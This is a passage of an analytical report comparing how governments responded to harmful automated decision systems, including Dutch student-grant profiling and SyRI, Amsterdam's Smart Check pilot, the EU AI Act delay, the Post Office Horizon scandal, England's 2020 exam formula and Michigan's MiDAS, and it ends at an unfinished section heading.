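The childcare affair did not prompt other agencies to find similar faults in their own systems. Dutch students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and from 2012 the student grant agency, DUO, used a risk profile to help decide whose living arrangements to check. Students scored higher if they were young, in vocational education or living close to their parents. The profile did not use nationality or ethnic origin, but students with a migration background more often had the characteristics that raised the score, so DUO selected them for checks more often.

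Journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023, almost two and a half years after the cabinet resigned over childcare benefits. The minister apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, and in November the government announced it would repay about €61 million to more than 10,000 students.

The government responded faster this time. It announced refunds 17 months after the exposure, whereas the first families in the childcare affair had waited 28 months for compensation. But it had not become better at prevention. Officials looking for another model that used nationality would have cleared DUO's profile, because the discrimination came from characteristics that seemed harmless. Finding it required comparing how often DUO checked different groups.

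In the 2024 debate, Six Dijkstra, a member of parliament, listed the tax authority, the employee insurance agency, the city of Rotterdam and DUO as bodies that had used unlawful or discriminatory algorithms to fight fraud. He thought people in these organisations had often noticed the problem, but those in charge had ignored them. He worried that parliament answered each new scandal with more frameworks. After a debate on DUO, for example, it had passed a motion for compulsory inspections of algorithms, modelled on the roadworthiness test for cars. He preferred a few clear principles and a regulator with real power.

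### A court stopped SyRI, and parliament passed a broader law

System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a Dutch system that combined records from several government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Agencies used it in only a few projects, in poor neighbourhoods, and the government kept the risk model secret. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found the system too opaque for people to check or challenge. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

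By then ministers were preparing a broader law on data sharing, usually known by its Dutch initials, WGS. It allows certain partnerships of public bodies, some including private companies such as banks, to pool and analyse personal data to fight organised and financial crime and to coordinate help for people with complex problems. The Tweede Kamer passed the bill on 17 December 2020, the same day its committee published *Ongekend onrecht*. Opponents called it "Super SyRI", and in 2021 the data protection authority advised the Senate to reject it. The Senate approved it in 2024, and it took effect in March 2025.

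The nickname is only partly fair. The law names the partnerships, limits their purposes and adds safeguards that SyRI lacked, including an independent committee that advises on whether the processing is lawful. Its supporters can argue that parliament did what the court had required and gave data analysis a firmer legal basis. But the court's ruling ended SyRI without reducing the government's interest in combining data about citizens. The law lets more organisations pool data, for more purposes, than SyRI did.

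### Amsterdam tried to build a fair model

Amsterdam took the problem of bias more seriously than any national agency had. It developed a machine-learning model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed closer investigation. Officials hoped the model would flag fewer people for investigation than caseworkers did, find more mistakes and treat different groups equally. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025.

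The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but left out nationality, gender and age. It also consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

The developers then measured how often the model flagged people in each group when investigators had found nothing wrong. The first version made this mistake more often for people with a migration background, even though it was not given their nationality. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases influenced the model more and others less. In tests on old cases, the groups' error rates became much more similar.

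In 2023 the city tried the model on new applications, and the bias returned in a different direction. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also failed to reduce investigations or find more mistakes than caseworkers did. After spending about €500,000, the city abandoned the project and went back to letting caseworkers choose which applications to investigate.

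The pilot shows that a model can pass a fairness test on old data and fail it on new applicants. One short pilot cannot show that a fair model is impossible, and caseworkers have biases too. The pilot is also the most encouraging Dutch case, because officials looked for the harm themselves and stopped before they put the model into regular use. They did so by choice, and another city could have skipped the tests or ignored the results.

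### Did the affair shape the EU AI Act?

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It places strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, and two of its provisions closely fit the childcare affair.

The first is point 5(a) of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. It covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The second, Article 27, requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using most of the systems in Annex III. An agency must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then send the results to a regulator.

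There is only weak evidence that the affair produced the provision on benefits. The European Commission included it, with the word "reclaim", in its first draft of April 2021, only three months after the Dutch cabinet resigned. The Commission had been planning rules for high-risk AI since at least February 2020, by which time the SyRI ruling had already provided another Dutch example.

The case is stronger for Article 27, because the Commission's draft did not require a fundamental rights assessment and the European Parliament added one in 2023. In the two years between, Amnesty International had used the affair to argue for compulsory human rights assessments, and the Dutch government had published its questionnaire. Members of the European Parliament had also formally questioned the Commission about the affair, institutional racism and algorithms. Campaigners across Europe wanted these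 assessments for other reasons too, so the affair was probably one influence among several. It gave people who wanted stronger safeguards a powerful example while the EU was already writing a law, so it didn't have to create the opportunity for reform.

Even in full force, the Act would cover only part of what went wrong. It would cover the tax authority's machine-learning model, but its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would therefore not have applied to the all-or-nothing rule, and it might not cover a simple scoring profile like DUO's. Dutch officials expect such gaps, and the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations is helping to develop a separate standard for detecting bias in profiling algorithms outside the Act's scope.

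### The EU postponed the duties days before they began

Most duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as lifts and toys.

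For benefits, the delay is 16 months. If the EU keeps to the new date, the duties will apply about 18 and a half years after the tax authority first used the all-or-nothing rule, about 14 years after the risk model came into use, ten years and four months after the Ombudsman's report, and almost seven years after the cabinet resigned.

Older systems may have even longer. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030, 13 years after the Ombudsman's report, to make existing high-risk systems comply, unless they significantly changed the design before then.

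| Response | Level of reform | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate repayment and hardship clause | Programme-specific fix | In effect |
| Algorithm register | Unenforceable guidance | In effect, voluntary and incomplete |
| Human rights impact assessments | Unenforceable guidance | In use, of uneven quality |
| Changes to general administrative law for algorithms | None yet | Under study |
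| GDPR limits on fully automated decisions | General safeguard, adopted before the exposure | In effect, but narrow |
| AI Act duties for benefits systems | Binding rule not yet in force | Start on 2 December 2027 |

### Was the delay justified?

The best argument for the delay is that agencies did not yet know how to comply. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms. For instance, a system must be suitably accurate, and people must be able to oversee it effectively. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these requirements into tests developers can carry out, but they missed their 2025 deadline. Some countries had also been slow to appoint regulators to enforce the rules. If the duties had started on time, agencies might have paid for paperwork they would have to redo once the standards arrived.

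Dutch experience gives this argument some support. The interior ministry acknowledged in June 2026 that more work was needed to develop a scientifically validated test for bias, and Amsterdam had failed to make its model fair despite much effort and money. Agencies facing duties they could not meet might fill in the forms without much thought, and would have more reason to classify their systems as low-risk.

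The EU could have postponed the technical requirements and kept the fundamental rights assessments on schedule. An agency doesn't need a technical standard to write down which groups its system might harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain. Dutch officials have had a questionnaire for this since 2021.

Deadlines also seem to help. Dutch ministries registered few algorithms until they agreed on a deadline, and then reported that they had registered all their high-risk systems on time. But two months before the AI Act's original deadline, agencies had barely begun to test systematically for bias. Legislators have moved that deadline once, which makes it easier to move again, and agencies that expect another postponement have less reason to prepare.

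On balance, the delay was reasonable for the technical requirements but hard to justify for the assessments. It was especially harmful in the Netherlands, where ministers had used the coming Act as a reason not to make registration compulsory themselves. They could still order their own ministries and agencies to carry out the assessments before December 2027.

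## Do the British and American scandals show the same pattern?

The British and American scandals broadly show the same pattern. The British and Michigan authorities stopped the harmful practices and later repaid or cleared many of the victims. None of the three scandals produced a strong new government-wide rule on automated decisions. The speed of the response varied far more than the outcome. England's exam regulator dropped its grading formula after four days, while the Post Office defended its accounting software for about twenty years.

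The table uses the definitions set out earlier.

| Step | Post Office | Exam grades | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | 1999–2000 | August 2020 | October 2013 |
| First internal warning | 1998–99 | By July 2020 | No clear date |
| Exposure | May 2009 in the trade press, December 2019 more widely | August 2020 | 2015 |
| Stop | 2013–15, for prosecutions | 17 August 2020 | August 2015 |
| Official finding | December 2019 | March 2021 | 2016 |
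| Redress | From December 2019 | 17 August 2020 | 2016–17 |
| New general safeguard in force | None | None | None |

### How a software fault became a conviction

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed managers called subpostmasters ran most of the branches. Their contracts made them liable for losses caused by their carelessness or mistakes, but in practice the Post Office blamed them for almost any gap between Horizon's figures and the cash in the branch.

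A fault that came to light in 2015 shows how a gap could arise. A subpostmaster in Dalmellington, in Scotland, was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch when the screen froze. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts then showed that the smaller branch should hold £32,000, which was £24,000 more than she had sent.

Subpostmasters had to balance their accounts regularly to keep trading. Someone with an unexplained shortfall could pay it, or sign a statement that the cash was there and hope the error would correct itself. Signing exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, and it doubled as she followed the instructions. The Post Office charged her with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence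 of theft. The Post Office dropped the theft charge after she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money.

The Post Office brought most of these cases itself, as a private prosecutor, so no independent prosecutor had to decide whether the evidence was good enough. In *Robogovt*, Ng (2025) counts 736 subpostmasters whom the Post Office wrongfully prosecuted from 2000 to 2014. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the total at about 1,000, including cases brought by other prosecutors. The public inquiry concluded in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them.

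Horizon fits the definition of ADM used here because investigators treated its figures as proof. The software therefore largely determined whether investigators concluded that money was missing, although people made the accusations of theft.

People warned of faults in Horizon from the start. In 1998 engineers working for the supplier reported that part of the accounting code was so poor that it needed rewriting, but their managers chose not to rewrite it. In 2004 an expert witness in a civil case between the Post Office and a subpostmaster called the system defective, and the Post Office settled. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, found that some senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the first version of Horizon could make errors.

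### From a magazine article to a judgment

Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009. Few people outside the industry noticed, so the table gives two dates for exposure. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, organised other victims into a campaign, and some members of parliament took up their cases. Under this pressure the Post Office hired forensic accountants, who reported faults in Horizon in July 2013.

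That same month a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, its main expert witness, had failed to tell the courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office then wound down its prosecutions. But it did not tell most of the people it had already convicted why their convictions might be unsafe, and in 2015 it ended the accountants' work.

Bates and 554 others sued. On 16 December 2019 the High Court ruled that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust" and that faults in the software could have caused the shortfalls. The judge also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters, says the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence.

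The ruling favoured the claimants, but they received little money. The Post Office had settled for £57.75 million a few days earlier, and legal costs and payments to the firm that funded the case left about £12 million for the claimants, or roughly £21,000 each.

### A television drama did what the judgment had not

By the end of 2023, four years after the judgment, the courts had quashed fewer than 100 convictions. Each person had to appeal separately, and many did not want to face a court or the Post Office again.

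In the first week of January 2024 ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama about the campaign. Journalists had already reported most of what it revealed, but millions of people watched it, and within a week of the final episode the prime minister promised a law to clear the victims. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act took effect on 24 May 2024 and quashed hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once, without appeals. Scotland passed its own law soon afterwards.

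Some lawyers disliked the precedent of parliament overturning decisions that belong to the courts. Ministers accepted that the law would probably clear a few guilty people, but judged this better than leaving hundreds of innocent people with criminal records for years. The slow pace of the appeals supports that judgment. Ministers also required anyone claiming compensation to sign a statement of innocence.

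The Act also did not cover about 100 subpostmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had prosecuted with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department was still reviewing these cases.

The drama only partly supports the hopeful claim that warning shots produce reform. It shows that public attention can change a law in under five months. But the harm had begun more than twenty years earlier, and nobody could have counted on a successful television series. Viewers also sympathised with the victims, so the quickest political response was to clear their names, which did not change how courts treat software.

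### Compensation and accountability are unfinished

By autumn 2025 the government had paid more than £1.2 billion to over 9,000 people through several compensation schemes. But Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes the process as slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office's own approach more than its lawyers. Some people died before they received anything, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025).

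One difficulty was that ministers had promised "full and fair" redress without defining it. In the first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, Williams asked them to explain that it meant what a civil court would award. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) followed in October. Since March 2026 the Cabinet Office has run a public dashboard on the inquiry's recommendations, which makes it harder for departments to neglect them unnoticed.

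The first volume covered the human cost and compensation. The other five, which will explain who knew what and when, had not been published by July 2026. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said he was "still some months away" from finishing and would publish all five together. He first has to let the people he criticises respond.

The delay also affects the criminal investigation, because the police have been waiting for the full report before recommending charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* carried a BBC headline on 1 December 2026 that the police were focusing on 15 suspects. It also listed a November report that Fujitsu had yet to make its promised contribution to the cost.

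The Post Office has not fully changed its habits. Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, which also had faults. The government agreed to compensate Capture's victims, but the Post Office opposed the first appeal against a Capture conviction to reach the Court of Appeal. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

### English courts still presume that computers work

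In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. From 1984, the law had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Commission, an official body that proposes legal reforms, thought this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999, the year Horizon began to reach branches. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the commission's conclusions were wrong.

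A defendant can rebut the presumption in theory, but needs evidence that the system has faults. The Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, asked repeatedly for Horizon's data before her 2010 trial, and her lawyers tried to have the case stopped because they had not received enough of it. The court refused, and a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. She went to prison while pregnant.

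There is a serious argument for some kind of presumption. Prosecutors rely on phone records, emails, card payments and breath tests every day, and trials would take far longer if they had to prove each time that every device had worked. But a law can distinguish a routine record that nobody disputes from a disputed one. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed such a law as an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. It would have abolished the presumption and allowed computer evidence in three situations:

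- Nobody challenges it.
- The court thinks that nobody could reasonably challenge it.
- The court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable.

Supporters pointed out that other countries manage with stricter rules. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned for the subpostmasters since before the judgment, citing the minister's own letter. According to the letter, parties in France must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and systems in Germany must meet formal test protocols.

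The government had asked for evidence on the subject between January and April 2025. Almost a year later it had still not proposed a law. Lord Beamish thought ministers had put the subject in the "too hard to deal with" category. After meeting the minister, Lord Arbuthnot believed she wanted to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases, rather than a new law. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on that understanding, and the bill became law in the spring without it.

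New court rules could help defendants obtain information about a system, but they would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how someone accused because of a glitch could prove it without access to the software. The new rules were not in place by the summer. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made by the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee on 29 June, left the existing parts on disclosure, expert evidence and hearsay unchanged.

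The Post Office could also still bring private prosecutions. In the same debate, according to Westminster Brief, the minister told peers that the government supported this long-standing right. So the Post Office's power to prosecute and the courts' trust in its software, the two legal conditions that let it convict so many people, both remained in place after the scandal.

### How a formula set exam grades

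When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, ministers cancelled that summer's exams and asked Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to keep grades in line with earlier years. For each subject, schools submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. For larger classes, Ofqual's formula ignored those grades and used only the rankings.

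For each subject at each school, the formula calculated the share of students who should receive each grade:

share = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

*C* is the share of the school's recent students who got that grade. *p* is the share of them expected to get it, based on their earlier exam results, and *q* is the same expected share for the 2020 students. *r* is the share of the 2020 students whose earlier results were on record.

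Suppose 10 per cent of a school's recent students got the top grade, when 12 per cent were expected to, based on their earlier exam results. This year's students did better in their earlier exams, so the expected share is 17 per cent. Those earlier results are on record for 80 per cent of them. The formula gives 10 + 0.8 × (17 − 12) = 14 per cent. In a class of 50, the seven students at the top of the ranking would get the top grade. Ofqual then adjusted the results so that the national totals resembled those of earlier years.

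Ofqual's formula was a reasonable way to predict a school's overall results, but a poor way to judge one student. An outstanding student at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade had little chance of getting one. The formula also favoured small classes. With five or fewer students there was too little data, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades, which were usually more generous. Private schools teach more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, more than twice the rise at state comprehensives.

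Ofqual published the A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. The formula had lowered about 39 per cent of the teachers' grades in England. Students protested outside the education department, and some prepared to sue. Scotland had already abandoned a similar method on 11 August, a week after publishing its results. On 17 August Ofqual let students keep their teachers' grade wherever it was higher than the formula's.

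Ministers could reverse the decision this quickly because, unlike in the Post Office case, hundreds of thousands of families learned of the harm on the same morning and a more popular set of grades was already on file. Using those grades cost the government little money, though it raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent. Some students had already lost their university places before the reversal.

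The warnings came too late to change much. In July, a former senior education official told ministers that the formula would produce unfair grades for many students. He no longer worked for the government, so his warning only loosely counts as internal. A parliamentary committee raised similar concerns the same month.

### Did a wider rule follow the exam scandal?

The immediate lesson ministers drew was about exams. When they cancelled exams again in 2021, the education secretary promised to trust teachers "rather than algorithms", and schools set the grades. In March 2021 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, concluded that any model would have struggled to win public confidence in the circumstances of 2020. It offered lessons to other public bodies that use models but had no power to enforce them.

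Britain had kept the GDPR's general limits on fully automated decisions after leaving the EU, and these might have applied. Ofqual said its process was not fully automated, because teachers and exam board staff took part. Nobody tested that claim in court before the formula was dropped.

In November 2020 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, recommended requiring public bodies to disclose any algorithm that significantly influences important decisions about people. The exam scandal made the subject more urgent but did not cause the centre's review, which had begun two years earlier. Roger Taylor happened to chair both the centre and Ofqual at the time of the scandal.

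The government responded a year later with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which an agency explains what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses, how it affects decisions and how staff oversee it. The government publishes these forms. The standard was voluntary until February 2024, when ministers made it compulsory for central departments. They later extended the requirement to some other public bodies.

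The standard was compulsory under government policy, not law, and departments were slow to comply. In November 2024 The Guardian found that no department had registered a tool since the standard became compulsory. The government published a batch of records soon afterwards, but parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 in January 2025. The standard is still unenforceable guidance on the scale used here, because no regulator can penalise a department that ignores it.

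While the standard was still voluntary, Agerbak, of the legal charity Public Law Project, argued that the public mostly learned about such tools from charities' investigations because the government rarely volunteered the information. Her main example was the benefits department, which used software to choose claims for investigation and would not say what information the software relied on. In December 2024 the charity obtained an internal assessment of one such tool, in which the department's analysts had found that it selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

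### Parliament loosened the limits on automated decisions

The most important British change since the exam scandal, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, loosened the restrictions on fully automated decisions. An organisation previously needed the person's explicit consent, a contract that made the decision necessary or a specific law that allowed it. Now it can usually automate a significant decision on any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. The stricter test still applies to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

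The Act still requires organisations to tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human review it. The Information Commissioner can enforce these duties. Parliament also left out a proposal from an earlier, unsuccessful bill to weaken the requirement to assess risks in advance, a change Agerbak had criticised.

Ministers argued that the old rule discouraged useful automation and, with some reason, that it was confusing. Under the new Act, a decision is fully automated if it has no *meaningful* human involvement, so an agency would find it harder to escape the rules by having staff approve whatever the computer produces.

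The Act relies heavily on people to object after a decision, whereas the old law prevented many such decisions from being made. Victims in the other scandals often did not object effectively, because they missed letters, lacked documents or assumed that the computer was right. The change therefore looks like a step backwards for automated decision-making in public services, even though a general safeguard remains in force.

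### How Michigan's computer found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to help save money and catch more fraud. Ng's start date of 2001 cannot be right, because Ng also credits the system to Governor Rick Snyder, who took office in 2011. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) dates the system's automated fraud findings to 2013–2015, and Ng gives the same years for the false accusations.

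MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with information from employers. Claimants reported their wages weekly, while employers reported them quarterly. According to lawsuits against the agency, the system sometimes spread the quarterly total evenly across the weeks. Like Robodebt's averaging, this could create a mismatch for someone who had reported their earnings honestly.

A mismatch of this kind shows at most that someone should check the records, but MiDAS turned it into a finding of fraud. It sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the system automatically recorded that they had committed fraud. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work.

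The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 would owe $10,000 before interest, including repayment of the original sum. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Ng reports that some people faced fines of up to $100,000, that about 1,100 filed for bankruptcy, and that the state collected more than $60 million in four years.

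### The error rate was 93 per cent, or 85, or 44

The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement. A fuller review in 2017 covered all the disputed findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| Type of fraud finding | Number reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
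| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44 per cent |

These add up to about 44,000 false accusations, so Ng's figure of more than 40,000 is about right, but it includes thousands of cases in which staff played a part. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but almost half of the people whom staff helped to accuse had still not committed fraud. A rule that only requires a human somewhere in the process would have prevented many of the errors, but thousands would have remained.

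### Lawsuits brought a settlement and a change in the law

Lawyers and a trade union filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and local journalists reported on the system that summer. In August, the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. In October, the US Department of Labor told all states that they had to investigate a computer match before stopping someone's unemployment benefits. This was the widest American response, though it covered only one type of benefit.

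In a 2017 settlement of the federal case, Michigan's agency agreed to use the automated functions only with human review, to reverse certain findings, and to refund the money. It had refunded about $21 million by that summer. Other victims wanted damages for lost homes and ruined credit as well as their money back, but the state argued for years that they could not sue it for damages. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could claim damages from state agencies that violated their constitutional rights, and the state settled that case for $20 million three months later.

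State legislators also changed the unemployment law in 2016 and 2017. The agency may no longer find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and decide independently that the person acted intentionally. The legislators cut the penalty for a first offence from four times the overpayment to an amount equal to it, and shortened the period that the agency can reopen.

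These changes are better targeted than most of the reforms in Australia or the Netherlands. They prohibit the step that caused the damage and reduce the harm when the agency still gets a case wrong. But they apply only to unemployment insurance, so another Michigan agency could build a similar system for a different benefit.

They have not made the agency reliable either. During the pandemic it demanded repayment from many people before their appeals were decided, and in 2024 it agreed to pay $55 million to settle another class action. The ban on findings made by a computer alone did not help these people, because their complaint was about debt collection.

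| Response | Level of reform | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Post Office stops prosecuting over Horizon shortfalls | One practice stopped | In effect, by choice |
| Reform of the presumption about computers | None yet | Ministers favour new court rules |
| Exam formula withdrawn | One system stopped | In effect |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Unenforceable guidance | In effect, with poor early compliance |
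| British limits on fully automated decisions | General safeguard, older than the exam scandal | In force, but looser since the 2025 Act |
| Michigan's ban on fraud findings by computer alone | Programme-specific fix | In force |

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Famous scandals are a biased guide to how governments usually respond. Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab looked at a larger sample. They asked experts in several countries for examples of government systems that officials had paused or cancelled, and searched news reports and official documents for more. By September 2020 they had found 61 in Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United States and Europe. They studied 12 in depth, including Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch fraud detection system SyRI, and interviewed 23 people.

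About half of the systems never reached regular use. Officials stopped three during development and nine after a pilot, and authorities banned or suspended another 18 in advance, mostly facial recognition. The remaining 31 were already in use. This is more encouraging than the scandals suggest, although the researchers caution that police may have unofficially tried some of the systems that were banned in advance.

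Most cancellations had more than one cause, so the numbers below add up to more than 61.

| Factor in the decision | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical investigation by the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

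The most common reason was that officials doubted the system was effective. Concerns about rights came up much less often. Once a system was in use, outside pressure seems to have mattered more. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical or investigative press coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. Nine of the 19 cases counted as legal action were city councils passing bans rather than people going to court.

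The study includes only systems that someone stopped, so it cannot show how often a harmful system survives criticism. Redden and colleagues also counted pauses and partial changes as well as complete cancellations. They included MiDAS because Michigan ended its automated fraud findings, but the agency kept the software. They also included SyRI, although the Dutch parliament later passed a law that allows more organisations to combine data. This report therefore treats cancellation as the lowest level of reform.

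The researchers recommended public registers of algorithms, more money for regulators and compulsory assessments of how a system might affect equality. They also proposed requiring any agency planning a new system to examine how similar ones had failed and explain publicly what it would do differently. This would be cheap and would have been useful in the Netherlands, where the student grants agency was using a discriminatory risk profile throughout the childcare benefits affair.

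*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) analysed 40 cases in which companies or public bodies had abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. It divided the typical campaign into six phases, from the discovery of the algorithm and the diagnosis of its harms to the decision to abandon it and its "death". The phases often repeated, as organisations defended or adjusted their systems and critics tried again. The sequence ends when the organisation gives up that one algorithm.

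## How long did reform take, and why did it narrow or stall?

Governments ended the five harmful practices at very different speeds. England's exam regulator took four days after exposure, and the Post Office took more than four years. But none of the governments brought a new general safeguard on automated decisions into force within five years. The speed and the narrowness of reform need separate explanations, because the pressures that made officials stop quickly did little to broaden the rules that followed.

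### The dates side by side

The Dutch affair and the Horizon scandal each came to light in two stages. The tables use the earlier date for both.

| Step | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon | Exam grades | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | Mid-2015 | 2009 | 1999–2000 | 13 August 2020 | October 2013 |
| First internal warning | January 2015 | Late 2012 | 1998–99 | By July 2020 | No clear date |
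| Exposure | December 2016 | August 2017 | May 2009 | 13 August 2020 | April to summer 2015 |
| Stop | November 2019 | December 2019 | 2013–15 | 17 August 2020 | August 2015 |
| Official finding | November 2019 | August 2017 | December 2019 | March 2021 | 2016 |
| Redress begins | July 2020 | December 2019 | December 2019 | 17 August 2020 | 2016–17 |
| New general safeguard in force | None | None | None | None | None |

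The lags follow from these dates.

| Lag | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon | Exam grades | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harm to exposure | About 1½ years | About 8 years | 9–10 years | None | 1½–2 years |
| Exposure to stop | 2 years 11 months | 2 years 4 months | 4–6 years | 4 days | Up to 4 months |
| Exposure to redress | 3 years 7 months | 2 years 4 months | 10 years 7 months | 4 days | 1–2 years |
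| Exposure to new general safeguard | None after 10 years | None after 9 years | None after 17 years | None after 6 years | None after 11 years |

The choice of exposure date matters most for Horizon. If exposure dates from the High Court judgment of December 2019, the harm stayed hidden for about twenty years, the Post Office had already stopped prosecuting by then, and redress began at once. The last row is "none" for either date.

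The redress row makes governments look faster at compensating victims than they were because it records only the first payments. Australia's courts approved the final Robodebt settlement in 2026, and the Dutch government hopes to finish paying in 2027. In June 2026 Alan Bates, who led the subpostmasters' campaign, told members of parliament that their compensation scheme was "an utter disaster". *Public inquiries* (Andrew Williams, 2026), a law professor's review for the Nuffield Foundation, reports Bates's complaint that the government had hired a large law firm to design the scheme, which forced victims to hire their own lawyers.

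In the Dutch and Horizon cases, most of the harmful period came before exposure. Less than a quarter of the years in which the Dutch tax authority applied its all-or-nothing rule came after the Ombudsman's report. Even if both governments had reacted immediately to the news, they would have been many years late. By contrast, Robodebt ran for about two-thirds of its life after the public knew about it.

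### None of five, or all five

The number of governments that reformed within five years of a scandal's exposure depends almost entirely on what counts as reform. The definition in each row below includes everything in the row above, plus a weaker kind of reform.

| What counts | Cases that qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A new general safeguard in force | None | 0 of 5 |
| Unenforceable guidance for the whole of government | Dutch childcare benefits, exam grades | 2 of 5 |
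| A programme-specific fix | MiDAS as well | 3 of 5 |
| Stopping the harmful practice | Robodebt and Horizon as well | 5 of 5 |

Horizon only just qualifies for the last row, because the Post Office began to wind down its prosecutions a little over four years after the first article. Australia does not qualify for the third row, because it reformed its welfare agency mainly from 2023, more than six years after exposure. Without the time limit, Australia would qualify and that row's total would rise to four.

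The top row excludes one general safeguard, the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions, because the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 for reasons other than these scandals. The limits took effect in May 2018, nine months after the Ombudsman exposed the Dutch affair, and they covered Britain during the exam scandal. Counting them would raise the top row to two, or to three with the later date for Horizon. Australia's new disclosure duty, which starts on 10 December 2026, is a better candidate for a late success, though a narrow one.

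Five cases is a small sample. If governments adopted a general safeguard after 45 per cent of such scandals, a random sample of five would still contain no successes about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). These five are also neither random nor fully independent, since two are British and the Dutch government was waiting for the EU. The count makes it hard to believe that general reform usually follows within five years, but it does not show that this almost never happens.

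### Did it matter who was harmed?

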